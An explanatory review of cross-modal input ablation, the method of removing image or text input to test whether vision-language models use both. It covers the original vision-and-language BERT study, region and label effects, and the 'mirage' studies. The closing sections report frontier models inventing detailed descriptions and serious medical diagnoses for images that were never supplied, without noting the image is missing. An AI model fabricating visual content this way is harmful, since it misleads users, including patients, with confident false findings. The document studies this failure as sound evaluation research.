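# Cross-modal input ablation: testing whether vision-language models use the image

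## What an ablation test is and what it can show

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and makes a prediction, such as a missing word in a caption or the answer to a question about the image. A correct prediction does not show that the model used the image. For example, a model may answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana without using the image at all. Cross-modal input ablation tests whether a model uses both inputs by removing part or all of one, leaving the model unchanged, and measuring how much worse it becomes at predictions about the other. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) introduced the method and named the two directions of influence. *Vision-for-language* is use of the image when predicting words, and *language-for-vision* is use of the text when predicting what an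 image region contains.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from such tests. Frank and colleagues concluded that word prediction depends on the image, because their models predicted hidden caption words clearly worse without it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, hold that models answer benchmark questions mostly from language; the four frontier models in their study kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the image. According to Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, models use the image but rely more on the general scene than on the object in question. These studies tested different models, removed different parts of the input and scored the results differently, so part of the disagreement is about what a change in a score can mean.

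### Two kinds of model

The earliest of these tests used *vision-and-language BERTs*, models from about 2019 to 2021 that extend BERT, a text-only network trained to fill in missing words. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (Bugliarello, Cotterell and colleagues, 2020) describes how they work. The caption enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the picture, a separate network called an object detector picks out *image regions*, rectangles that each probably contain an object, and produces a list of numbers describing each region's contents. Frank and colleagues gave their models 36 regions per picture. During training, a special symbol replaces some words, and the model has to recover them from the remaining words and the regions. Most of these models are also trained to predict what a blanked region contained. Single-stream designs run words and regions through one network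 from the start, while dual-stream designs process them separately for some layers and then pass information between them.

Most current systems are *generative vision-language models* (generative VLMs), which write an answer instead of filling a gap. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *LatentLens*. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small learned connector, the projector, converts each vector into the format in which a language model represents words. The resulting *image tokens* join the tokens of the text prompt in one sequence, and the language model then predicts the answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens per picture, and InternVL3.5 uses 256 (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). In Qwen3-VL, a recent version of this design, the connector merges each two-by-two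 block of visual features into one token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

Two features of this construction matter for ablation. An experimenter often can't remove a dog from the input by deleting a single token, because each image token starts from one square of a grid. The language model has also usually learned from a great deal of text before it receives any image. In their main experiments, Krojer and colleagues keep both the encoder and the language model frozen and train only the projector. Such a model has a strong *language prior*, an expectation of the answer from the words alone.

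### Masking, ablating and loss in bits

*Masking* and *ablating* both remove part of the input. The experimenter masks an item for the model to predict, and ablates an item to test whether the prediction depends on it. Suppose a photograph shows a girl playing tennis, and the caption mentions her. Masking hides the word "girl", while ablating removes the part of the photograph where she stands. The two can look identical in the model's input, because Frank and colleagues used the same mask symbol for words to predict and for words they had ablated. Only the masked items count towards the score.

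An experimenter can ablate a whole modality (all of the image or all of the text) or only part of it. *Region ablation* removes only the part of the image that the word or question refers to, which tests *grounding*, the dependence of a word or answer on that region. Frank and colleagues compared three conditions for each hidden phrase: the full image, the image without the matching object, and no visual information. They also had the model predict the class of a hidden image region given the full caption, the caption without the matching phrase, or no caption. For a generative VLM, the coarsest ablation is the *no-image condition*, in which the model gets the same question without the image. To ablate a region for such a model, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, extracts the main noun phrase from the question, finds the matching area with a detector, and blurs it.

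The usual score for masked words is a loss in bits, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.25 gives 2 and 0.125 gives 3, so the loss rises by one bit each time the probability halves. If a phrase has several hidden tokens, its loss is the sum of theirs.

Suppose two photograph captions each have one word hidden. The first caption is "A ___ hits a tennis ball", and the hidden word is "girl". In the photograph, the girl stands in front of a banner for a girls' tournament. The second caption is "The bride and ___ cut the cake", and the hidden word is "groom".

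| What the model receives | "girl": probability | "girl": loss | "groom": probability | "groom": loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and full image | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |
| Caption, image without the person | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |
| Caption only | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |

Removing the whole image raises the loss on "girl" by 2 bits, from 1 to 3. Removing only the girl from the image raises it by 1 bit, because the banner still helps predict the word. Removing the image doesn't change the loss on "groom", however well the model can process images, because the other words already give the answer.

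Generative VLMs are more often tested on accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. A finer measure compares the probabilities the model gives to all possible next tokens before and after ablation. Zhang uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability with the intact image to its probability with the altered one. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability with the intact image. The result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) argues for KL divergence over the change in entropy (how unsure the model is). For example, a model might give "yellow" 0.95 and "green" 0.05 without the image, and the reverse with a photograph of an unripe banana. The entropy is the same in both cases even though the image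 changed the answer, while the KL divergence is about 3.8 bits. Unlike the loss, KL divergence doesn't take into account which answer is right, so it registers a harmful influence of the image as readily as a useful one.

### When nothing changes

Frank and colleagues recommend ablation partly because the hypothesis that a model uses an input is falsifiable. If removing the input changes nothing, the hypothesis fails. This reasoning is sound for the prediction being tested but is a much weaker basis for a conclusion about the model. Lan and colleagues encountered this problem on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. When they deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%. They suggested that this could be due to redundancy among the tokens, questions that can be answered from a coarse impression of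 the scene, or regularities of language. The measurement itself is a fourth possible explanation for an unchanged score.

A vision-language model can ignore the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes to every question, and it kept all its correct answers when a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray.

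*The text suffices* for some items, as with the bride and groom, so even a model that would use the image elsewhere gains nothing from it. A *text-only control*, a language model that never receives the image, helps identify these items if it has been trained on similar text. In the study by Frank and colleagues, BERT's loss on the hidden caption words was 7.44 bits, and further training on captions alone reduced it to 5.39. If they had used BERT without this training as the control, they would have credited vision with about two bits of improvement that came from familiarity with captions. The other remedy is to use questions that can't be answered from the text alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six models on questions written for this purpose, and their accuracy fell to roughly 1 to 9% when the images were withheld.

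If removing part of an image barely changes a model's output, the rest of the image may have been enough to support it. Object detectors draw overlapping rectangles, so a girl whose own region has been removed may still be half visible in her neighbour's. Frank and colleagues therefore also removed every region that covered about half or more of the target. In a generative VLM, the encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, deleting tokens after that stage may not remove what the patches showed. Even when a region is removed completely, the surroundings can suggest what was there, as a tennis court suggests a racket. In Zhang's test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, blurring the relevant region left the model's probabilities almost unchanged (a KL divergence under 0.05) on 41.5% of samples, compared with 6% when the whole image was blurred.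 The model therefore does respond to images, but these figures don't show whether the region mattered so little because the surroundings gave the answer away or because the model makes poor use of detail.

Accuracy can miss an ablation's effect because it is based only on the final answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is still yes and accuracy doesn't change. Lan and colleagues therefore recorded the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". When they blacked out the object in question, Qwen3-VL-32B still said it was present in 90% of POPE cases, compared with 96% before. But the gap narrowed across the models they tested, so the missing pixels had affected the outputs. When a model must choose from a short list of answers, its answer can also stay the same after ablation by luck. To account for this, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language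 Models* (2026) degrades the image in steps and counts an answer as insensitive only if it stays fixed throughout. Any such count also needs comparison with the *chance level*, the score that guessing or a constant answer would obtain.

### When the score drops

A drop in performance after an ablation may mean that the model needed the removed content, but the model may also have done worse because the altered input is unlike anything it normally receives.

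Three of the multimodal systems in the X-ray study demonstrably use the radiograph, since their answers tend to follow the finding when another patient's X-ray replaces it. Lotfinia and colleagues gave these systems a square of random noise or the cat photograph instead, and asked whether a given finding was present. Whenever the systems answered, they answered No. They kept between 25.1 and 41.3% of their correct answers, all of them to questions where No was right. One system, Gemma-4-26B, replied to 1,562 of the cat photographs that it could not answer because there was no chest, a sensible reply that still counts as a lost answer. The size of the drop here depends on how a model treats an absurd input and on how many of the questions have No as their answer, so it is poor evidence of how much each ordinary answer relied on the X-ray.

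Wording has a similar effect when there is no image. Asadi and colleagues distinguish *mirage mode*, in which the experimenter asks about a missing image without mentioning that it is missing, from *guess mode*, in which the experimenter tells the model that the image is missing and that it should guess. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse in guess mode, although the same information was missing in both.

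Experimenters have two main defences. One is to use a less disruptive filler. Frank and colleagues, for example, replaced ablated regions with the average of all the region features in their data, which is uninformative but not strange. The other is to use an *image swap* instead of removal, replacing the image with another real one whose correct answer the experimenters know.

### Needed and sufficient

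Ablation tests whether a model needed an input for a prediction. Zhang puts the question as "would the answer change if this evidence were absent?" Attention maps, which show the parts of the picture a model weights most, don't answer that question, because a model can carry information forward without using it in the output. Comparing a multimodal model with a separate text-only one doesn't answer it either. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that neglect one of their inputs, points out that adding a visual component also adds trainable parameters, which may raise the score even if the pictures are irrelevant. Ablation avoids this problem because it tests the same trained model with and without the input.

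Whether the model needed an input is a separate question from whether that input would have been enough alone. In the tennis example, removing the girl loses 1 bit. But if the experimenter keeps her, removes everything else, and the probability of "girl" stays at 0.5, then her region alone supplies all 2 bits that the image provides. The two figures differ because the banner carries some of the same information. If the banner carried all the information that the girl does, removing either one would change nothing, and an experimenter who tested them separately might conclude that the model used neither.

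The same problem arises between the image and the text, which matters for the view that models answer mostly from language. A high score without images shows that the words were enough to answer those questions, but not that the model relied on them when it also had the picture. It may take the answer from the image when there is one and use the question alone only when there is not. Lotfinia and colleagues raise this objection to removal tests in general, so they built their audit around swaps, which keep the words the same but replace the picture with one that can require a different answer.

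## The view that word prediction depends on the image: the original ablation test

By 2021 several groups had released vision-and-language BERTs and made claims about how these models combine their inputs. The developers of VL-BERT said it would use the image to predict missing words. Lu and colleagues, who developed ViLBERT, hoped their training method would make the model rely more on language when predicting what an image region contained. Frank and colleagues designed cross-modal input ablation to test such claims. Earlier researchers had mostly inspected attention weights, from which Cao and colleagues (2020) concluded that text dominates in two of the same architectures. Ablation instead showed that word prediction depended heavily on the image, while region prediction hardly depended on the text.

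### Five models trained alike

Frank and colleagues tested two dual-stream architectures, LXMERT and ViLBERT, and three single-stream ones, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. The developers' released versions differed in training data, training tasks and much else, so a difference between two of them could have had many causes. Frank and colleagues therefore reused models from *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, which two of them had co-written. In that study, all five architectures started from BERT's weights and trained for ten passes over 2.77 million web images and their accompanying short texts, from the Conceptual Captions dataset. They were trained to predict masked words, predict the object class of masked regions, and judge whether a caption belongs to an image. They also used the same vocabulary and the same fixed number of image regions, so their losses are directly comparable.

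The same study trained each architecture ten times from different random seeds. A single run can be misleading, as when LXMERT's recall on a caption-retrieval test fell 10 points below its ten-run average. Frank and colleagues averaged their ablation results over the ten seeds, and for most models the spread was too small to see on a plot.

They tested on the validation set of Flickr30k Entities, which has 1,000 photographs with five sentences each. Annotators had linked phrases in these sentences to boxes around the objects they refer to, so an experimenter knows which part of the photograph to remove for a given phrase. The set contains 14,433 pairs, each consisting of a phrase and its object or objects, and 78% of the phrases refer to a single object.

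The test has two halves, or diagnostics, with three conditions each:

| Condition | Vision-for-language: the model predicts a masked phrase from | Language-for-vision: the model predicts a masked region from |
|---|---|---|
| None | the rest of the caption and the full image | the rest of the image and the full caption |
| Object / Phrase | the rest of the caption and the image without the matching object | the rest of the image and the caption without the matching phrase |
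| All | the rest of the caption only | the rest of the image only |

In both diagnostics, the model makes a kind of prediction it was trained to make. The test therefore needs no extra training and no added classifier, which could itself learn the task.

### Predicting words with less of the image

The vision-for-language diagnostic masks all the tokens of one phrase and adds up their losses:

loss = −Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | unmasked words, image regions)

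Here wᵢ is the correct token at masked position i, and the sum runs over the masked positions. The average region feature replaces each ablated region. If the image helps, the loss should be lowest with the full image, higher without the object and highest with no visual information.

The results followed that order. Removing the whole image worsened word prediction by up to 25%. The effect was largest for ViLBERT and smallest for VisualBERT. VL-BERT behaved differently from the other models, and Frank and colleagues left the explanation to later work. Removing the object had a small effect compared with removing everything, although they had expected the object to matter more than the rest of the picture.

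Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar result in *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language*. They ran the published version of LXMERT on about 214,000 held-out sentences, with and without the image. To remove the image, they cut the connections through which it reaches the words instead of replacing it with filler, so the model processed text alone. When they masked content words, the correct word was among the model's top five predictions 76% of the time with the image and 56% without it. For stop-words (common words such as "the" and "of") and punctuation, the figures were 98% and 96%.

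One of their sentences was "A person performs a stunt jump on a ___". With the picture, the model's five best guesses were "motorcycle", "bike", "ramp", "bicycle" and "cycle". Without the picture, they were "building", "wall", "beach", "field" and "street", which fit the grammar but don't appear in the photograph.

The choice of words to mask therefore strongly affects how important the image appears. Under the usual training procedure, which masks tokens at random, almost half of the masked tokens are stop-words or punctuation, and Bitton and colleagues found an overall fall from 89% to 78%. Frank and colleagues masked only phrases that refer to something in the photograph, so the image had a good chance of helping. Their figure of 25% would probably be lower for a random sample of caption words.

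### Overlapping boxes

Because object detectors draw overlapping boxes, Frank and colleagues needed a rule for which other regions to remove along with the target.

The common measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It works badly when a large box covers a small target. Suppose the target is a tennis racket in a box of 40 by 50 pixels, and a box of 100 by 200 pixels around the girl holding it contains the whole racket. The shared area is 2,000 and the combined area is 20,000, so the IoU is 0.1. A rule that removes boxes with an IoU above 0.5 would leave the girl's box in place, even though it shows the whole racket.

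Frank and colleagues defined *intersection over target* (IoT) to deal with this. It divides the shared area by the area of the target alone. In the main test they removed every region with an IoT above 0.5. The girl's box has an IoT of 2,000 / 2,000 = 1, so it was removed too.

IoT has the opposite weakness, because it can miss boxes much smaller than the target. If the girl is the target, a 30 by 30 pixel box around her face has an IoT of only 900 / 20,000, or 0.045. The Object condition therefore leaves that box in the input, and her face may well be enough for the model to guess "girl". A box around the entire court has an IoT of 1 because it contains her completely, so the condition removes it, along with some of the scenery.

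To see how much leakage mattered, Frank and colleagues varied the threshold. The lower they set it, the more regions they removed and the worse the models predicted the phrase. At low thresholds, removing the object and its overlapping regions hurt prediction more than removing the rest of the image afterwards. So removing the object had a small effect in the main test partly because neighbouring boxes still showed it. It is harder to say how much those boxes contributed, because a lower threshold also removes more of the surroundings, which may account for some of the extra loss.

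### How much of the drop is information from the image

The text-only control makes the figure of 25% harder to interpret. After further training on captions, for as many rounds as the multimodal models, BERT had a loss of 5.39 bits on these phrases. The multimodal models had a lower loss than BERT when given the image and a higher loss without it.

If a model lost only the benefit of the image, it should perform about as well as a text-only model with the same text training. These models did worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them has a loss of 5 bits with the image and 6.25 bits without it, a rise of 25%. On that scale, the caption-trained BERT has a loss of 5.39 bits from the same words, which is 0.39 bits higher than the model's loss with the image and 0.86 bits lower than its loss without it.

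This shortfall has at least two possible causes. One is that the multimodal models always had an image in training, so an input without one is unfamiliar. Each replacement vector is an ordinary average, but the models would not have seen a picture whose regions all have the same contents. The other is that the models may have learned less from the text than BERT did because the picture so often supplied the answer. In that case they do depend on the image, but the shortfall exaggerates how much information the image adds to the words.

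There is evidence that an uninformative filler can itself lower a model's score. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *How to Adapt Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models to a Text-only Input?*, asked such models about the usual appearance of things, such as the colour of a cow. No picture goes with these questions, so leaving the image out removes nothing useful. CLIP-BERT, another single-stream model, had a median score of 44.3 over nine phrasings of the questions when it ran on text alone, and 33.1 when average visual features were added. LXMERT's score fell from 42.8 to 37.3, a difference smaller than the variation between phrasings, and VisualBERT's barely changed. Other fillers gave different scores. Hagström and Johansson used different training runs from those of Frank and colleagues, so their figures can't be used to correct the 25%, but they make it likely that some of the drop in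 some of the models came from the replacement.

They also found that BERT, after training on LXMERT's training text, scored 49.1, higher than any of the three multimodal models scored without the image, no matter how it was left out. It is therefore not surprising that, in the original test, a caption-trained BERT did better than multimodal models without their images.

Training a model with the image missing from some examples could separate the two causes, because the model would have practice at working from text alone. Frank and colleagues removed inputs only at test time, which leaves the size of the image's contribution in doubt. Their conclusion that the models had learned to use vision-for-language still holds, because two comparisons with different weaknesses support it. The models beat the caption-trained BERT when they had the image, which an unfamiliar input can't explain. The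 same trained models also did worse without the image, so their advantage over BERT is unlikely to come only from differences in architecture or training.

### Predicting regions with less of the text

The language-for-vision diagnostic instead tests whether the model uses the caption to predict masked image regions. Frank and colleagues masked the region that best matched the annotators' box, and the regions that overlapped it, by setting their features to zero. The model then had to predict which of 1,601 object classes the region contained. When they ablated the whole caption, replacing it with a single mask symbol gave the same results as replacing each word with one.

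The correct answer in this task is a set of probabilities. The detector might give a region 0.6 for "woman" and 0.4 for "girl", and the model has to reproduce those numbers. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

loss = Σ P_detector(c) × log [P_detector(c) / P_model(c)]

The sum runs over all classes c, and P_model is the model's prediction from the unmasked regions and the words.

Removing the matching phrase raised this loss by 0.5 to 3%, and removing all the text raised it by 1 to 10%. LXMERT was the least affected and ViLBERT the most. All the differences were statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with thousands of items, but most were small. In the slides for their conference talk, Frank and colleagues summarized the finding as "models do not use language for the vision task". This slightly overstates the result, since removing all the text raised ViLBERT's loss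 by 10%.

The percentages for words and regions also come from different losses, so they are not strictly comparable. The region loss, KL divergence, reaches zero if the model copies the detector's output perfectly, but the word loss stays above zero when several words fit the gap equally well. A version of the region task described below, with a loss closer to the word loss, gave a similarly small effect, so the difference in losses is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

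The study found that the models relied heavily on the image to predict words but made little use of the text to identify image regions. This counts against the claim that vision contributes little to word prediction. It also shows that an imbalance between modalities does not necessarily mean that a model neglects the image.

### The search for the cause

Frank and colleagues then tried to find out why the models made so little use of the text.

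Frank and colleagues could largely rule out architecture as the cause, since all five designs showed the same pattern, though it may still affect how strong the pattern is. LXMERT passes the regions through five layers of their own before combining them with the words, and they suggested that these layers are enough to solve the region task from the picture alone. ViLBERT, which has no such layers, used the text most.

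The *loss function* was another possible explanation. A detector spreads small probabilities over many unlikely classes. If that spread is similar across a picture's regions, a model can copy much of it from neighbouring regions, with little use of the caption. Frank and colleagues retrained UNITER with a cross-entropy loss, which counts only the detector's most likely class and should make the neighbours less informative. After this change, removing the phrase raised the loss by 1% and removing all the text raised it by 4%, much as before.

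*Initialisation* could matter because all the models started from BERT, so they were good at language before they received any images. Frank and colleagues trained UNITER and ViLBERT from random weights instead. They also trained UNITER on the region task alone before the joint training, once starting from random weights and once from BERT's. Starting from random weights made word prediction worse, and training on regions first made region prediction better. Neither changed how much worse the models predicted when the other input was missing.

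Frank and colleagues also examined *co-masking*, which means masking the regions that overlap a masked one during training. Without it, a model can infer what a masked region shows from an overlapping region that is still visible. Lu and colleagues had argued that co-masking makes a model rely more on the caption to predict what a masked region shows. To test this, Frank and colleagues retrained UNITER without co-masking and with overlap thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, using both IoU and IoT. The model's use of text stayed the same in every case, which is evidence against Lu and colleagues' argument.

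This left the *labels*, the classes that the models learn to predict, which come from the object detector with no human check. To check the labels, Frank and colleagues took the 10,159 items in which the noun in the caption was also one of the detector's classes. The detector's top class matched the noun in only 38% of them. The noun was among the top three classes in 55% and among the top ten in 75%. Most of the confusion was within broad categories, especially people, where 60% of the labels were wrong by this standard, usually because the detector had chosen a different word for a person.

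Such labels could teach a model to ignore the caption. Suppose the caption says "girl", and the detector gives the region a probability of 0.6 for "woman" and 0.4 for "girl". A model that uses the caption and predicts "girl" with probability 0.9 and "woman" with 0.1 has a loss of 1.08 bits. A model that ignores the caption and gives each class 0.5 has a loss of 0.03 bits. If this happens often enough in training, using the text doesn't lower the loss.

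### Why the labels remain a suspicion

Frank and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" the detector's labels are unsuitable for teaching language-for-vision. They did not show this, because they never trained a model on clean labels to see whether it would use the text more.

They changed the labels at the evaluation stage. First they scored the region predictions against the nouns in the captions instead of the detector's classes. In the None condition the answer was then in the text, yet most models still made almost no use of it. Then they kept only the items on which the detector's top class agreed with the human noun, and again found no difference. These checks show that bad labels in the test were not hiding an ability the models had. Both results would be expected if bad labels in training had kept the models from acquiring that ability, but almost any other obstacle in training would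 produce them too.

One such obstacle is that pictures are repetitive. According to *Vision-Language Intelligence* (2022), a survey of the field, predicting a missing word takes sophisticated language understanding, whereas a model can recover a missing image patch from the patches around it without any text. Co-masking only partly prevents this shortcut, because it removes the boxes that overlap the target and leaves the rest of the scene.

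The captions are another possible explanation. Training masks a random region of the image, and the short text that accompanies a web image may not mention most of its regions. Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, measured the share of words in a caption that match a label a detector gave to the picture. The average was 11% for Conceptual Captions, compared with 42% for MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with captions by paid annotators. The 11% is equally consistent with a detector that uses the wrong words and with captions that don't mention most of what is in the picture. If the captions are the problem, better labels would not help much. Training the same model on human labels, and separately on fuller captions, would distinguish these explanations.

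### What became of region prediction

Frank and colleagues recommended that developers stop using the detector's labels if they wanted models that use language to interpret images as well as the reverse. They also called for more tasks in which text helps to interpret the image, such as detecting the objects that a sentence mentions. Many developers instead stopped training models to predict image content, as Frank and colleagues knew several had already done. They wondered whether the asymmetry came partly from years of engineering for tasks with language output, such as visual question answering.

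Developers had a practical reason to drop region prediction. Hendricks and colleagues trained a model similar to ViLBERT with and without each task, then tested it on finding the picture that matches a caption in a dataset it had not trained on. With all three tasks, the model ranked the right Flickr30k picture first for 41.9% of captions. The figure was 41.1% without region prediction, after some retuning of the training settings, and 20.2% without word prediction. On MSCOCO, leaving out region prediction raised the score slightly, from 21.3% to 22.4%.

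Dou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers*, observed that two of the strongest models of the time, ALBEF and VinVL, were trained without the task of predicting image content. They tried two new versions of the task on a model that divides the picture into square patches. In one, the model had to pick out the original patch from among patches of other pictures. In the other, it had to predict a code that a separate network had assigned to the patch. Neither version uses a detector's labels, yet adding the task did not improve performance on their benchmarks, so noisy labels can't be the only reason that predicting image content brought so little benefit. This evidence about the asymmetry is indirect, however, because a model could learn to use text when predicting patches without improving on benchmarks that require answers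 in words.

Some developers kept the task. *Training Vision-Language Transformers from Captions* (2022) describes a model that reconstructs missing pixels from the caption and the remaining image patches, after each patch is masked with a probability of 0.6. But the generative VLMs that have since become standard write text and have no output for the contents of an image region, so the language-for-vision diagnostic can't be run on them in its original form. Only the vision-for-language half of the method can still be used, usually with a question about the image in place of the masked phrase.

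## The view that models answer mostly from language

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford use no-image tests of generative VLMs to argue that a high score on a visual benchmark is poor evidence that a model understands images. The argument began about ten years ago in visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture, with models that received only the question.

### Earlier evidence, 2016 to 2024

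Sim and colleagues describe two early findings in their survey. Jabri and colleagues (2016) found that a model could get competitive scores on visual question answering without the image, and Agrawal and colleagues (2016) found that models relied on the first few words of the question. For example, the answer to a question that begins "How many" is a number, and some numbers come up far more often than others. In a counting test by Parcalabescu and colleagues (2021), a model answered "two" 51% of the time.

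Researchers first tried to fix the questions. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Goyal and colleagues (2017) rebalanced a popular dataset by pairing similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built test sets in which the usual answers differ from those in the training data. A model that has learned only the usual answers should do badly on both.

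*Behind the Scene* (Cao and colleagues, 2020) studied UNITER and LXMERT, two of the architectures that Frank and colleagues later ablated. These models have a summary token that collects information from the words and the image regions, and in visual question answering it put more attention weight on the words. Attention is weak evidence of which inputs an answer depended on, but Zhu and colleagues (2022) got a similar result by hiding inputs. They tested models that navigate by following written directions, a task in which vision ought to matter most. According to Sim and colleagues, performance dropped sharply when words were hidden, but not when all the visual input was.

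In *MM-SHAP* (2022), Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank (not the Frank of the original ablation test) proposed a measure that allows for overlap between what the words and the picture reveal. The measure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It masks many random combinations of words and image patches, records how the model's output changes, and averages each item's effect over the combinations. The share that belongs to the text is then:

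text share = Σ |φᵢ| over the text items / Σ |φᵢ| over all items

Here φᵢ is the average effect of adding item i. For example, treat the question and the picture as one item each, and suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 with neither, 0.8 with the question alone, 0.5 with the picture alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the question raises the probability by 0.7 if the picture is absent and by 0.4 if it is present, an average of 0.55. Adding the picture raises it by 0.4 if the question is absent and by 0.1 if it is present, an average of 0.25. The text share is 0.55 / 0.80, or 69%. A simple ablation of the picture would lower the probability by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8.

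ALBEF, an image-and-text model from 2021, had an average text share of 62.4% on one set of tests when tuned for visual question answering, and 56.0% when tuned to find the object a phrase describes. The balance therefore depends partly on the task a model has learned, and neither version came close to ignoring the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to generative VLMs. Text contributed more than the image in every model and task they examined, although the image contributed more when a model explained its answer than when it gave the answer.

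A large text share does not necessarily indicate a strong language prior, because the question also specifies what to look for in the image. If an experimenter hides the word "colour" in "What colour is the banana?", even a model that interprets images perfectly will change its answer. The no-image condition avoids this problem because it leaves the question intact.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported that many questions in popular benchmarks did not require the image and that some had leaked into the models' training data. A text-only language model could solve over half of the questions in one of these benchmarks, ScienceQA, according to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024). As a remedy, the first paper proposed MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions from six existing benchmarks, each reviewed by hand to make sure that it required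 the image. The best of 16 models scored under 60 on average.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Two years later, Asadi and colleagues ran the no-image condition on four of the most capable models of the time: a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used six benchmarks, which cover radiology, medical examinations, microscopy, university subjects and two kinds of video. The prompts were the same with and without images, so a model that received no image still had instructions to answer from it. Asadi and colleagues then computed a *mirage score*:

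mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images × 100%

A score of 100% means that the model did just as well without the images. The 70 to 80% range covers the four models' averages over the six benchmarks. The benchmarks' averages over the four models varied more, from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable.

The study also reports how many questions three models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The accuracies below are these counts divided by the number of questions, and the mirage scores are calculated from these accuracies.

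| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 62% | 71% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45% | 64% | 71% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32% | 69% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations) | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 67% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49% | 66% | 75% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 78% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% | 63% |
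| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 68% | 73% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 45% | 81% | 55% |

The MMMU-Pro results are the most favourable to the language view. The benchmark was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, but newer models still got 45 to 50% of its four-option questions right without the images, about twice the chance level. Asadi and colleagues argue that such filtering can't work for long, because public benchmarks end up in the web text on which the next models train. When the prompt named the benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which hints that this exposure matters.

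The averages also obscure Gemini-3-Pro's gain from images, which was the largest of the three models on all three benchmarks. On each one, it had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them. Asadi and colleagues state that for every pair of model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. The table contains two exceptions, both for Gemini-3-Pro. Without images, it scored 32% on MicroVQA and 38% on MedXpertQA-MM, and images added 37 and 40 points. Different prompts may account for these exceptions, since prompt wording affected the same model on the same two benchmarks.

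The mirage score also gives full credit for lucky guesses. This matters most for VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, where all 430 questions are yes-or-no.

### Descriptions of images that did not exist

A model may answer a multiple-choice question without an image simply because it has to choose an option. Asadi and colleagues therefore also tested models on open questions with no image. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. One question is "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide." The researchers sent each question as text only and did not mention that an image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response acknowledged the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of responses that did neither.

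GPT-5 answered the question about tissue with kidney and described its tubules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described its branching fibres. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. In a related test, the experimenters asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times per kind. The diagnoses leaned towards serious disease, including conditions that could lead to urgent treatment.

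The mirage rate depends heavily on wording. Asadi and colleagues found that adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate in all but one of the models they tested with extended reasoning. The companies' chat applications noted the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface. But when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1", the applications produced mirages at a similar rate.

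Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with other inputs in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They gave models an all-black image, a wrong image from the same field or an image from another field. Their judge had a caption of the image the model received, so a response that correctly described the wrong image did not count as a mirage. Across 15 training setups based on ten models, the original models still produced mirages in 45 to 88% of cases.

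The mirage rate and the mirage score measure different failures. A high mirage rate on Phantom-0 means that a model describes images without detecting that they are missing. It doesn't show that the model can do well on a benchmark without images, because Phantom-0 has no correct answers. The content of a mirage also need not come from the question. For example, the words "histology slide" don't make kidney a likelier answer than heart muscle. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of two open models' internal activity, suggests that some mirages resemble an imagined picture while others are ordinary guesses from the text.

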